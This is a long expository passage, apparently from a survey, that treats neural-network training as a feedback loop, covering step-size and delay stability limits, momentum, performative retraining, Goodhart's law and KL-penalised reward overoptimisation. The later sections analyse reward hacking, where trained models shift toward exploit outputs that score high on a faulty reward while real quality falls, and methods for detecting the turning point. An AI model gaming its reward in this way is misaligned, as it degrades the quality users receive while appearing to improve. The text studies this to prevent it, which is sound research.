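The lasting variance has two standard remedies. One is to reduce the step size during training, and Hu and colleagues work through a schedule under which both the average deviation and the variance fall in inverse proportion to the number of steps. The other is to keep η constant and use a running average of the parameters as the finished model. By their formula for the running average, giving each new value a weight of 1% reduces the variances of 0.05, 1 and 19 above to 0.0046, 0.0050 and 0.0055. On a perfect bowl, averaging thus removes almost all of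 the accuracy penalty of a large step. It doesn't affect stability, because the average is outside the loop and the updates never use it.

Averaging can't remove all of the error if the slope of the loss steepens faster on one side of the minimum, w*, than on the other. Integral action still makes the average gradient zero, but the average position is then not w*. Hu and colleagues construct a loss with its minimum at zero for which constant-step training settles, on average, above zero. The running average converges to the same wrong value. Smaller steps reduce this error because they reduce the swings that cause it.

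### Delay

Now let each update use a gradient from d steps ago:

e(t+1) = e(t) − ηλe(t−d).

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PipeMare*, prove that this loop is stable only if ηλ is below 2 sin(π/(2(2d+1))).

| Delay d, in steps | Limit on ηλ | Period of the swings at the limit, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 42 |

Following a wave round the loop gives the same formula. The parameter accumulates its corrections, so it keeps rising while they are positive and peaks about a quarter of a cycle after they do. The delay therefore has to add only another quarter of a cycle to make the correction half a cycle late. The update itself adds half a step to the delay on average, so a quarter of a cycle is d + ½ steps and the whole cycle is 4d + 2 steps. A wave with that period changes by up to 2 sin(π/(4d+2)) times its amplitude in one step.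 When ηλ equals that number, the corrections are just large enough to keep the wave going.

For long delays the limit is close to 1.57/d, matching the rule of thumb of 1.6 divided by the delay. The room was stable at any K below 1, however long its thermometer's delay, but in gradient descent a long enough delay destabilises any step size. This is because an accumulator amplifies waves more the slower they are, without limit.

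Yang and colleagues simulated the loop at ηλ = 0.2, where the formula allows a delay of up to 7 steps, and it diverged quickly with a delay of 10. They also fitted a linear regression with 12 parameters for a million steps at many combinations of step size and delay, and the boundary between convergence and divergence followed the formula. They were studying a way of training large networks that puts successive layers on different processors and never makes a processor wait, so the early layers receive the most outdated gradients. With 100 processors and each batch cut into 10 pieces, their expression gives the first processor a delay of 20 steps, which limits ηλ to 0.08. In Mellum 2's reinforcement learning, where answers could be two steps old, the limit would be 0.62 if old answers acted exactly like old gradients.

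Delay also slows convergence when the loop is stable. *A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates* (2018) shows that, across bowl-shaped loss functions with a given range of curvatures, gradient descent with delayed gradients is no faster than waiting for each step's gradient to arrive before taking the next step.

### Steep and shallow directions

A model with billions of parameters can move in billions of directions, and their curvatures differ. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) state in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* that, along each principal direction of the bowl, an update multiplies the deviation by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the curvature in that direction. One step size therefore produces many loop gains at once.

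The steepest direction limits η, which slows convergence in the shallowest direction. In a bowl with a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in the other, the steep direction is stable only if η is below 0.02. At η = 0.01, the steep direction settles in one step, but the shallow direction has a multiplier of 0.99 and needs 459 steps to lose 99% of its deviation. The best compromise is η = 0.0198, where both multipliers have a size of 0.98 and both directions need 231 steps. At η = 0.021, the shallow direction would improve slightly faster, but swings in the steep direction would grow by 10% per step.

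Noise makes the compromise step size of η = 0.0198 look worse. If σ² = 1 in both directions, the lasting excess loss in the steep direction is 0.5 at η = 0.0198 and 0.005 at η = 0.01. Halving the step size doubles the training time but cuts this part of the loss by a factor of 100. The benefit may be larger in practice, since batch noise tends to be stronger in steep directions.

The stability limit of ηλ = 2 is exact for a quadratic loss with fixed curvature. It is only a guide for a neural network because the curvature changes as the parameters move. Full-batch training often brings the largest ηλ to about 2 and holds it there, a behaviour called the "edge of stability". *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (Litman, 2026) tries to explain why this happens.

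### Momentum as a filter

Most optimisers don't apply the latest gradient on its own. They apply a running average of recent gradients, a technique called momentum. Lee and Lee treat the averaging as a filter, Q(z), that sits between the sensor and the correction. Let z be the number by which a deviation multiplies at each step. The deviation k steps ago was then its present value divided by zᵏ, so Q(z) is the sum of the filter's weights, each divided by the matching power of z. The possible values of z are the solutions of

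z − 1 + ηλQ(z) = 0,

and the loop is stable if all of them are smaller than 1 in size. Plain gradient descent has Q = 1, which gives z = 1 − ηλ again. A pure delay of d steps has Q = 1/zᵈ, and the equation then yields the sine formula of Yang and colleagues.

Momentum that keeps a share μ of the old average and gives the new gradient a weight of 1 − μ has

Q(z) = (1 − μ) / (1 − μ/z).

This filter passes a steady gradient unchanged. It multiplies a gradient that changes sign at every step (z = −1) by (1 − μ)/(1 + μ), which is 1/19 for the common choice μ = 0.9. The loop gain for the fastest wave is therefore only ηλ/19, and the limit on ηλ rises from 2 to 38. The room weakened its fastest wave by the same factor of 19, because it too kept 0.9 of its state at each step. Many implementations leave out the factor 1 − μ, which makes every step ten times as large, so their limit on ηλ is 3.8.

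The drawback of momentum is persistent ringing. At μ = 0.9, for any loop gain between 0.026 and almost 38, deviations oscillate and fade by about 5% per step. On a bowl with one curvature, this is slower than plain gradient descent, which can settle in one step. Momentum is faster on the bowl with curvatures of 100 and 1. A step size of 0.1 gives loop gains of 10 and 0.1, which are both inside the range, so both deviations fall a hundredfold in about 88 steps instead of the 231 that plain gradient descent needs.

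Momentum also prevents the sharp rise in noise near ηλ = 2. With λ and σ² both equal to 1, Liu, Ziyin and Ueda's formula gives a variance at ηλ = 1.9 of 1 with momentum and 19 without it. At ηλ = 0.1 momentum makes almost no difference.

More smoothing can make the loop less stable. Lee and Lee analysed filters that smooth the gradient twice in a row. With shares of 0.7 and 0.85, such a filter almost blocks a gradient that alternates in sign, which alone would suggest a step-size limit of 140. The true limit is 0.68, about a third of the limit without smoothing. Each stage of smoothing adds lag, and two stages plus the accumulating parameter can delay a slow correction by half a cycle, so the loop becomes unstable through oscillations with a period of about 23 steps. In 605 test runs on a fixed bowl-shaped loss, the loops became unstable within about half a percent of the predicted step sizes.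 A multiplier that training adjusts adds another accumulator to the loop and carries a similar risk.

### Retraining as a slower outer loop

All of these loops run inside one training run, on data that the model doesn't affect, but a model in use can affect its own future data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a loan applicant a high interest rate because its model predicts a default, which makes default more likely. The paper calls such predictions performative and studies what happens when an organisation keeps retraining on data its latest model has influenced.

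Suppose that a navigation app predicts the travel time on one road. The road would take 60 minutes if the app predicted zero, and every predicted minute puts off enough drivers to shorten the true time by s minutes. Each week the app's developers retrain it to predict what happened the week before. The prediction θ then follows

θ(t+1) = 60 − sθ(t).

If s = 0.5, a first prediction of 60 is followed by 30, 45 and 37.5, and the predictions converge on 40, which is correct. If s = 1, they alternate between 60 and 0 indefinitely. If s = 1.1, the correct prediction is 28.6, but an app that starts at 30 goes to 27, 30.3, 26.7 and 30.7, and the swings grow by 10% a week. Each retraining fits the previous week's outcome exactly, but the new prediction changes the next week's outcome and so is wrong again.

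The general theorem uses three constants. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The authors measure this with the earth mover's distance, the average distance by which one would have to shift the data to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness, β, limits how fast the gradient changes as the data or the parameters change. This β has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty. The third constant, γ, is the smallest curvature of the loss. If the parameters change by one unit, the data move by at most ε, which changes the gradient by at most εβ. The minimum then moves by at most εβ/γ, because the gradient changes by at least γ for every unit of distance. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most

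ρ = εβ/γ,

and it converges to a single stable model if ε is below γ/β. The ratio ρ acts as the loop gain. In the app, where the loss is half the squared error, β and γ are both 1 and ρ = s.

After t retrainings, the remaining error is at most ρᵗ times the original, which is how *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states the result. At ρ = 0.9, reducing the error a hundredfold can take 44 retrainings, or almost four years if they happen monthly. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that no better general guarantee exists for plain retraining, and that including data from earlier versions improves the guarantee. In the app, training on the last two weeks of data instead of one raises the limit on s from 1 to 2.

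Retraining can converge even when the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender scoring 18,357 real loan applicants who could adjust three of their ten recorded characteristics in response to the model. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the applicants responded weakly and failed to converge when they responded strongly. A variant that took one gradient step per round also converged for weak responses, although none of the tested sensitivities met the condition that guarantees convergence. The guarantee doesn't cover language models because their loss lacks the positive minimum curvature the theorem requires. A developer could still estimate ρ by comparing how far each retraining moves the model with how far the previous retraining moved it.

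### Past the threshold

When ρ exceeds 1, the outcome depends on the direction in which the world responds. In the app, a high prediction lowers the true time, so the feedback is negative and smaller corrections restore stability. At s = 3, full retraining multiplies a deviation by −3, but moving only a quarter of the way towards the retrained prediction takes the app to the correct value, 15 minutes, in one step.

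The bank's loop has positive feedback. Suppose that 5% of borrowers would default anyway and that each predicted percentage point adds s points to the default rate. At s = 0.5 the prediction settles at 10%. Above s = 1 it climbs steadily, without oscillating, until it hits some outside limit. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) analyses a case of this kind and proves that, once ε exceeds γ/β, gradient steps diverge at every step size. Smaller steps only slow the divergence. Lowering the gain of the corrections can therefore stabilise the other loop but not the bank's, although the theorem has the same threshold for both.

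Another option is to penalise large parameters, which increases γ. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that this can eliminate the solutions worth finding. The app shows a milder version of the problem. With s = 1.1, a penalty of ¼θ² makes retraining converge, but to a prediction of 23 minutes for a drive that takes 35. Smaller steps would have stabilised the same loop at the correct value.

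The main result of Anagnostides and colleagues is that, past the threshold, finding a stable model by any method is in general as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which most computer scientists expect no fast algorithm. This holds even if the loss is quadratic and the data shift in proportion to the parameters, provided there are many parameters and each has a fixed range.

There may also be no stable model. Perdomo and colleagues describe an outcome that is 0 whenever the model predicts ½ or more and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining on the latest data then makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Real outcomes can also change abruptly at a threshold. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point to public schools that give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off. In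 data from Wisconsin, the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cut-off.

Their solution is to draw at random from the sequence of models that a suitable learning algorithm produces. They prove that this mixture approaches stability no matter how strongly the models affect the data. This means that no single model would have done appreciably better on the data the mixture generates. For squared error, retraining on all past data is a suitable algorithm. In the example with the jump, its predictions fluctuate around ½ by smaller and smaller amounts. Each new round of data has less weight than the one before, which works like a shrinking step size.

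Several learners can together destabilise a system that would be stable with any one of them alone. If three rival apps predict the travel time on the same road and each has s = 0.5, their combined sensitivity is 1.5 and the swings grow. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) prove that learners who try to predict the same outcome can go from stability to instability and then to chaos if they update too fast.

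Retraining can converge to a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which, for any ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining is stable and converges to the worst available model, judged by each model's loss on the data it produces. With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, each round shrinks the distance to that model by a quarter. The model fits its own data well, so neither oscillation nor measured error would reveal the problem.

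## Mathematical theory: a stable loop that follows a faulty measure

The thermometer that reads 2 degrees low makes the controller work towards 22 °C instead of the 20 °C that the room's owner wants. Suppose that the room would be at 0 °C without heating. In the settled room the temperature x equals K times the error 22 − x, so

x = 22K / (1 + K).

| K | Settled temperature | Distance from 20 °C |
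|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.6 °C | 2.4 too cold |
| 9 | 19.8 °C | 0.2 too cold |
| 10 | 20.0 °C | None |
| 14 | 20.5 °C | 0.5 too warm |
| 18 | 20.8 °C | 0.8 too warm |

The true error is zero at K = 10 and grows at higher gains, while the measured error falls from 2 degrees at K = 10 to 1.2 at K = 18. The loop is stable up to K = 19 with or without the offset, because a constant offset doesn't change how deviations multiply from one step to the next.

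### Why high gain passes on sensor error

Feedback multiplies the set point, and any error in the sensor, by

T = L / (1 + L).

Åström points out that T and the sensitivity function, S = 1/(1 + L), add up to 1 at every frequency. A loop that suppresses disturbances well has S near 0, so T is near 1 and the loop reproduces its sensor's errors almost in full. In the room, the distance from 20 °C is 2T − 20S, which is the sensor's contribution minus the leftover error. At K = 10 both terms are 1.8 degrees, so they cancel.

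If the room needs to warm by r degrees and the sensor reads b degrees low, the shortfall from finite gain and the overshoot from the sensor error cancel at K = r/b. The best gain therefore changes with the weather, because r does. An engineer who knew b well enough to choose that gain could instead lower the set point by b and raise K as far as stability allows.

With high gain, feedback can make a good system out of bad components, provided the sensor is accurate. Åström's formula for small changes implies that at K = 10, a 10% drop in heater power lowers the room temperature by only about 1%, while a 10% error in the thermometer's readings shifts it by about 9%.

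Engineers often stop a loop from following fast sensor noise by letting its gain fall at high frequencies, which makes T small there. This doesn't help with a constant offset, because its frequency is zero and the loop needs high gain at low frequencies to reject slow disturbances. Integral action reduces S to 0 for constant signals, so T is 1, the offset has its full effect, and the room settles at 22 °C at any gain that keeps the loop stable.

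### Proxy strength and step size

Training a model with one parameter, x, can lead to the same formula. Let the proxy score fall with the square of the distance from 22 while the true objective peaks at 20, and let a penalty pull x back towards a reference model at 0. Training maximises

−½(x − 22)² − ½βx².

The slope is zero where 22 − x = βx, so the optimum is x = 22/(1 + β). Substituting K = 1/β gives the thermostat's formula. The step size η doesn't affect the optimum, but each update multiplies the distance from it by 1 − η(1 + β), so training is stable only if η is below 2/(1 + β).

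| β | 1/β | Training settles at | Stability limit on step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 17.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 20 | 1.82 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 20.95 | 1.90 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 21.8 | 1.98 |

With β = 0.1 and a step size of 1.9, the optimum is exactly right, but training diverges from it in oscillations that grow by 9% per step. With β = 0.01 and a step size of 0.1, training converges smoothly, but to a value 1.8 too high.

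The heated room became unstable at K = 19, yet training at 1/β = 100 is stable, because the two objectives are scaled differently. The room's equation is the same as gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1 on K × proxy − penalty. Raising K enlarges every correction, and 0.1(1 + K) reaches the stability limit of 2 at K = 19. Dividing the objective by K gives proxy − β × penalty, where β = 1/K. This has the same optimum, but strengthening the proxy relative to the penalty no longer enlarges the steps. A developer who multiplies the reward by 10 instead of dividing β by 10 therefore strengthens the proxy and also enlarges the steps, unless the optimiser rescales the gradient. Instability and overoptimisation could then appear in the same run without either causing the other.

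A smaller step only postpones overoptimisation. With β = 0.01 and a step size of 0.1, x starts at 0, passes 20 at about step 24 and continues towards 21.8. With half the step size, it passes 20 at about step 48 and approaches the same value. In both runs true quality rises and then falls, although x never overshoots 21.8.

### The exact solution with a KL penalty

Language model training usually penalises KL divergence rather than squared distance. The distribution that maximises average reward − β × KL is

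new probability = reference probability × exp(reward/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives this from the condition that reward − β × log(new probability/reference probability) must be the same for every output. If it were higher for one output than for another, shifting a little probability towards the first would improve the objective.

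Gans applies the formula to a model with three possible outputs. An output's acceptability is the chance that it is what the user wanted. The reward is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious score unrelated to quality.

| Output | Reference probability | Acceptability | Spurious score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre answer | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
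| Exploit | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Gans shows that average acceptability starts at 0.743 and tends to 0.4 as β tends to zero.

| β | Good | Mediocre | Exploit | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 1 | 52% | 45% | 2% | 0.557 | 0.753 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 92% | 2% | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
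| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.002 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.401 |

As β falls to 0.035, training mainly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. Few mediocre answers then remain, and the only way to gain more reward is to replace good answers with exploits. Below about β = 0.008, the trained model is worse than the untrained one. Every row is an exact optimum, so step size and delay do not contribute to the decline.

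As 1/β increases, average acceptability changes at a rate equal to the covariance of acceptability and reward among the model's current outputs, so it peaks where that covariance reaches zero. Average reward changes at a rate equal to the variance of the reward, so it never falls. In the untrained model, the correlation between acceptability and reward is 0.88, and a developer who checked the reward there would think it was a good measure. The correlation reaches zero at β = 0.035 and is negative below that.

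Making the exploit rarer gives limited protection. With a reference probability of 2%, the exploit becomes as common as the good answer at β = 0.006. With a reference probability of one in a million, 20,000 times lower, this happens at β = 0.0015, only about four times lower, because the exploit's odds grow exponentially with 1/β.

### Goodhart's law and its kinds

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind it. In the paper's basic model, a regulator wants a high value of a goal G but can see only a proxy M, and accepts any state in which M is above some threshold.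 Raising the threshold increases the optimisation pressure.

Random error alone is enough to cause regressional Goodhart, which affects every imperfect measure. If M is G plus independent, bell-shaped noise that varies as much as G does, on average half of any unusually high score is noise. The goal still rises with the proxy, but by less than the proxy does.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches states unlike those in which people observed the link between proxy and goal. The proxy may have been a simplification that worked only in the ordinary range, or the link itself may change outside that range. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for.

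Causal Goodhart arises when the regulator's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A teacher who alters test scores raises the measure without increasing what pupils know. Someone who uses a map of wind speeds to site windmills may build so many that they slow the wind. Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. In one story, which may be a legend, colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

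The thermometer with a constant offset fits none of these, because its reading always differs from the temperature by the same amount, so more gain can't make the room more than 2 degrees too warm. Gans's exploit is closer to the extremal kind, since the reward tracks quality for common outputs but not for the rare output that scores highest.

Regressional and extremal effects require selection but not intervention, so they can occur without a feedback loop. In best-of-n sampling, for example, the system generates n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. It changes no parameters, so it has no step size and nothing that could oscillate. Yet *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that true quality can rise and then fall as n grows. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports a case in which true reward peaked near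 n = 512 with a learned checker but kept rising with a checker that executed the answers.

### Proxies that leave something out

Many proxies are accurate about what they measure but omit other things that people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, and reducing any attribute frees resources for the others. The proxy increases with each attribute it includes, but it omits at least one. An AI system then pushes the proxy towards its highest possible value, by any route.

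The theorem's main condition is roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If this holds, and an attribute omitted from the proxy can fall far enough, people end up below any given level of wellbeing. The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among those still acceptable to people. From there, the system can always reduce the omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy score, so the proxy's maximum must lie outside the acceptable states. The theorem holds for every optimisation algorithm, so a smaller step size does not prevent this outcome.

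Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with a content feed that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community wellbeing. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the feed starts at 2, 4, 6 and 6, for a utility of 18. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Shifting resources to these two raises utility at first, because they start lower than the others and utility is highest, at 20, when all four are 5. But the proxy is highest at 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where utility is only 14.1.

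The loss in this example is moderate because negative values would also use up the budget, so diversity and wellbeing stop at zero. The theorem's unlimited loss requires attributes that can fall indefinitely and keep freeing resources as they do, but real attributes may have a floor. The loss also depends on the theorem's condition on the world, because if utility and cost were both plain sums, trading one attribute for another would leave people no worse off.

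Speed does matter if people can replace the proxy along the way. Suppose they check the state of the world at regular intervals and each time build a new proxy from the attributes they currently value most for the resources used. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, within some distance of the current state, any gain on such a proxy is a real gain, provided the system wastes no resources. Improvement is therefore guaranteed if the system's speed multiplied by the time between checks is less than that distance. Doubling the time between checks halves the permitted speed, much as a long delay in gradient descent lowers the limit on ηλ. This is the closest the theory of faulty proxies comes to the engineers' trade-off. Beyond the limit, the theorem gives no guarantee of improvement, but it doesn't predict oscillation either.

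### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether a KL penalty can make a faulty reward safe to optimise. They write the reward as true quality plus an error. The answer depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. The error has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A model could copy its reference almost all the time but produce outputs with errors above t with probability 10/t. This raises the average reward by about 15, whatever t is. At t = 1,000, the extreme outputs make up 1% of the total and the KL is 0.15. At t = 1,000,000, they make up one in 100,000 and the KL is 0.0003. The penalty nearly vanishes, but there is also almost no improvement in quality, because nearly every output is what the reference model would have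 produced. With an exponential tail, the same strategy gives a KL of about 10 however large t is.

In the exact solution, a heavy tail makes Z infinite for every β, so no optimum exists, however large the penalty. A bounded reward removes this problem but can introduce another. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system whose developers cap its rewards, which leaves it with no incentive to avoid very large losses.

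If the tails are light and the error is independent of quality, however, average quality rises as it would under a perfect reward, because the factor exp(reward/β) splits into one part for quality and one for error. Part of the KL divergence comes from the change in error, but average quality never declines, and if quality has no upper limit, its average grows without bound as β tends to zero.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails. The larger reward model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked approximately normal, which suggests light-tailed error. A search for high-scoring inputs also found none worth exploiting. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out heavy tails.

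Yet overoptimisation happens with reward models of this general type. Kwa and colleagues think this is because error depends on quality, and they show that a slight dependence is enough. Suppose quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward is exact for outputs with quality above 1 or below −1, but has an error with a standard deviation of 2 for those in between. The error averages zero at every level of quality. Even so, as the selection threshold rises, almost all the selected outputs come from the noisy middle, and their average quality stops growing. Kwa and colleagues say that this average tends to 0, but by my calculation it tends to 1, the top of the noisy range.

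These results are also relevant to the controller that Ziegler and colleagues built to hold the KL at a target. Kwa and colleagues argue that, once the reward is large, a policy with a fixed KL budget can gain more reward by making its exploits more extreme than by keeping its ordinary answers good. A controller could hold the KL exactly on target while this happened.

### Whether anyone can locate the turning point in advance

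Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that nobody can know beforehand when optimisation will start to do harm. They build on a distinction that El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). Further optimisation is useless under the weak form of the law and harmful under the strong form. Which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between proxy and goal. Maier and colleagues reason that developers can't know that tail because they can't express the true goal mathematically. For a general-purpose system, the gap can grow in many directions that the proxy doesn't constrain, which makes the strong form a plausible default. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, such as stopping early enough to leave a safety margin.

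The argument is weak where it infers that nobody can measure the gap because nobody can write down the goal. People can judge individual outputs without a formula for quality, and several methods use such judgements. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a sample of outputs that have both a proxy score and a true score, and finds the selection strength at which the marginal gain in true quality is zero. For a soft version of best-of-n, which picks high-scoring answers with higher probability instead of always taking the top one, this is the strength at which the covariance of the two scores is zero.

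HedgeTune relies on a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded measure of quality, but it does not hold for all of them. Suppose that the lower half of outputs by proxy score are bad, the next 49% are good, and the top 1% are bad except for the top one in a million of all outputs, which are good. Best-of-n then returns a good output 92% of the time at n = 5, 0.1% of the time at n = 1,000 and almost always at n = 10 million. The theorem does hold for best-of-n if quality rises and then falls as the proxy score increases, which is the case most people worry about.

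*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for when to stop training that requires no sample of true scores, only a limit on how wrong the proxy can be. It treats rewards as directions in space and assumes that the true direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. A step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction is sure to improve the true reward if φ + θ is less than 90°. φ can be calculated from the proxy's gain per unit of distance, which shrinks as training runs into the limits of what is possible. Training should therefore stop when that gain drops below sin θ times its maximum, which is half the maximum if θ is 30°.

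True reward eventually fell in 19.3% of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments in small simulated environments. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee no longer holds if the true angle is larger than θ.

Every one of these methods needs outside information about the true goal, so Maier and colleagues are right that the turning point can't be found from the proxy alone. They are also right about rare events. If Gans's exploit had a probability of one in a million, a developer who labelled 10,000 outputs of the reference model would miss it 99% of the time. Judging by the sample, lower values of β would always seem better, but the exploit would take over at 0.0015. A setting that works for one kind of error also may not suit another. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking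 in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found no single selection strength that was best on both of its measures for every kind of error.

Their remedy has a similar difficulty, because setting a safety margin requires an estimate of the point it is measured from. A fixed limit chosen without that estimate may stop training too late, or stop a run that was going well. *EvalStop* (2026) compared ways of halting reinforcement learning runs and found that stopping at a fixed fraction of progress ended 64.5% of healthy runs, while a rule that used outside evaluations wrongly stopped 1.5%.

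Developers can also look for the turning point as they approach it. *Better Call Reward* (2026) proposes tracking the correlation between proxy and true reward over recent outputs and treating a drift towards zero as a warning. But *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes cases in which this correlation tends to zero while the true goal keeps improving. A correlation near zero is therefore a reason to check quality directly, and a clearly negative one is a reason to stop optimising.

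Direct checks can catch even the one-in-a-million exploit, because training makes it common before it dominates. At β = 0.002 it accounts for about 5% of outputs, so a sample of 100 would almost certainly include it. By β = 0.0015 it accounts for half. A developer who lowers β by 10% at a time and checks after each reduction would probably notice the exploit in time. One who halves β between checks could skip the range where the exploit is common but not yet dominant.

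## Experiments on step size and delay in neural network training

Experiments that vary step size and delay are the clearest tests of the feedback model. On a bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent is stable up to a loop gain ηλ (step size times curvature) of 2, and delay lowers that limit. Neural networks, whose curvature changes during training, behave differently at the limit.

### Training at the stability limit

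Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which computes the gradient over the whole training set at every step. Hardly anyone trains networks this way, but it removes gradient noise from the experiment. They tracked the sharpness, the largest curvature of the training loss in any direction. With a fixed step size η, the sharpness rose until it reached about 2/η, then stayed at or just above that value.

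In one experiment, a small network learned to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The step size was 0.01, so the limit was a sharpness of 200. When the sharpness passed 200, the parameters began to swing by growing amounts along the steepest direction, as they would on a bowl. After about 215 steps, the swings were large enough to make the loss jump. The loss then rose on some steps but fell steadily over longer stretches, whereas on a bowl the run would have diverged. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. They found it in many image networks and in a transformer, the type of network behind language models. With momentum, the sharpness levelled off at the higher limit that the theory gives for momentum.

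Staying below the limit was possible but very slow. When the researchers trained one image network along the smooth path that infinitely small steps would take, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay stable throughout, the step size would therefore have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, almost 180 times larger, the network finished training in 329 steps.

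Lowering the gain didn't produce a lasting safety margin either. Cohen and colleagues let a run reach the stability limit, at a sharpness of 200, and then cut the step size by a third, which raised the limit to 300. The sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped only at the new limit. The controller's gain in the heated room could be lowered without changing the room, but a network's loop gain is the step size times the sharpness, and the sharpness grew until the product was back at 2.

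### How the swings flatten the loss

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why such runs don't diverge. Imagine a valley that gets narrower in one direction, and suppose that ordinary descent leads towards the narrow end. Let x be the distance from the valley floor, measured across the valley, and let y be the sharpness minus 2/η. Two equations then describe the process approximately:

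x(t+1) = −(1 + ηy(t)) x(t)

y(t+1) = y(t) + η(a − ½c x(t)²)

Here a is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and c is the strength of the flattening effect. The process has four stages.

1. While x is tiny, descent raises the sharpness by ηa per step.
2. Once the sharpness exceeds 2/η, y is positive and each step multiplies x by a number below −1. The parameters jump from one wall of the valley to the other, higher each time.
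3. On the walls, the loss is lower where the valley is wider, so the gradient also pushes the parameters towards the wide part. This push depends on x², so it has the same direction on both walls. The jumps across the valley cancel out, but the push accumulates. Once x² exceeds 2a/c, the sharpness falls.
4. When the sharpness drops below 2/η, the swings shrink, the push fades and the sharpness starts to rise again.

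Damian and colleagues call this a negative feedback loop. It is an outer loop around the one in which the gradient corrects the parameters. Its set point is a sharpness of 2/η, and the inner loop's oscillations provide the correction.

The outer loop can overshoot too. Suppose η is 0.01, the sharpness rises by 0.1 per step, and the swings are only 1% of their balancing size when the sharpness passes 200. They take about a hundred steps to grow large enough to matter, and by then the sharpness is about 209. The swings then overshoot to more than three times their balancing size and drive the sharpness down to about 191. In this simplified model the cycle continues without fading. The sharpness accumulates the push from the swings, which themselves accumulate the effect of excess sharpness, and two accumulators in a row delay a correction by half a cycle.

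Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, found that in real networks the sharpness overshoots when a run reaches the edge, but later swings fade. The overshoot explains the spikes in loss at that point. One of Marion's remedies is to keep a larger minimum swing so the flattening begins sooner. In the example, starting the swings at 10% of their balancing size reduces the overshoot from 9 to 6.

The delay also depends on the run's history. Itin (2026), in *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability*, analyses a loop whose gain rises slowly through the limit. Swings shrink while the gain is below the limit, then have to regrow once it is above. With a momentum of 0.9, a gain that starts at half the limit exceeds it by 8% before the swings regain their original size, and one that starts at a tenth of the limit exceeds it by 12%. Measurements on a network with a controlled rise in gain matched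 the theory, and noise shortened the delay as predicted.

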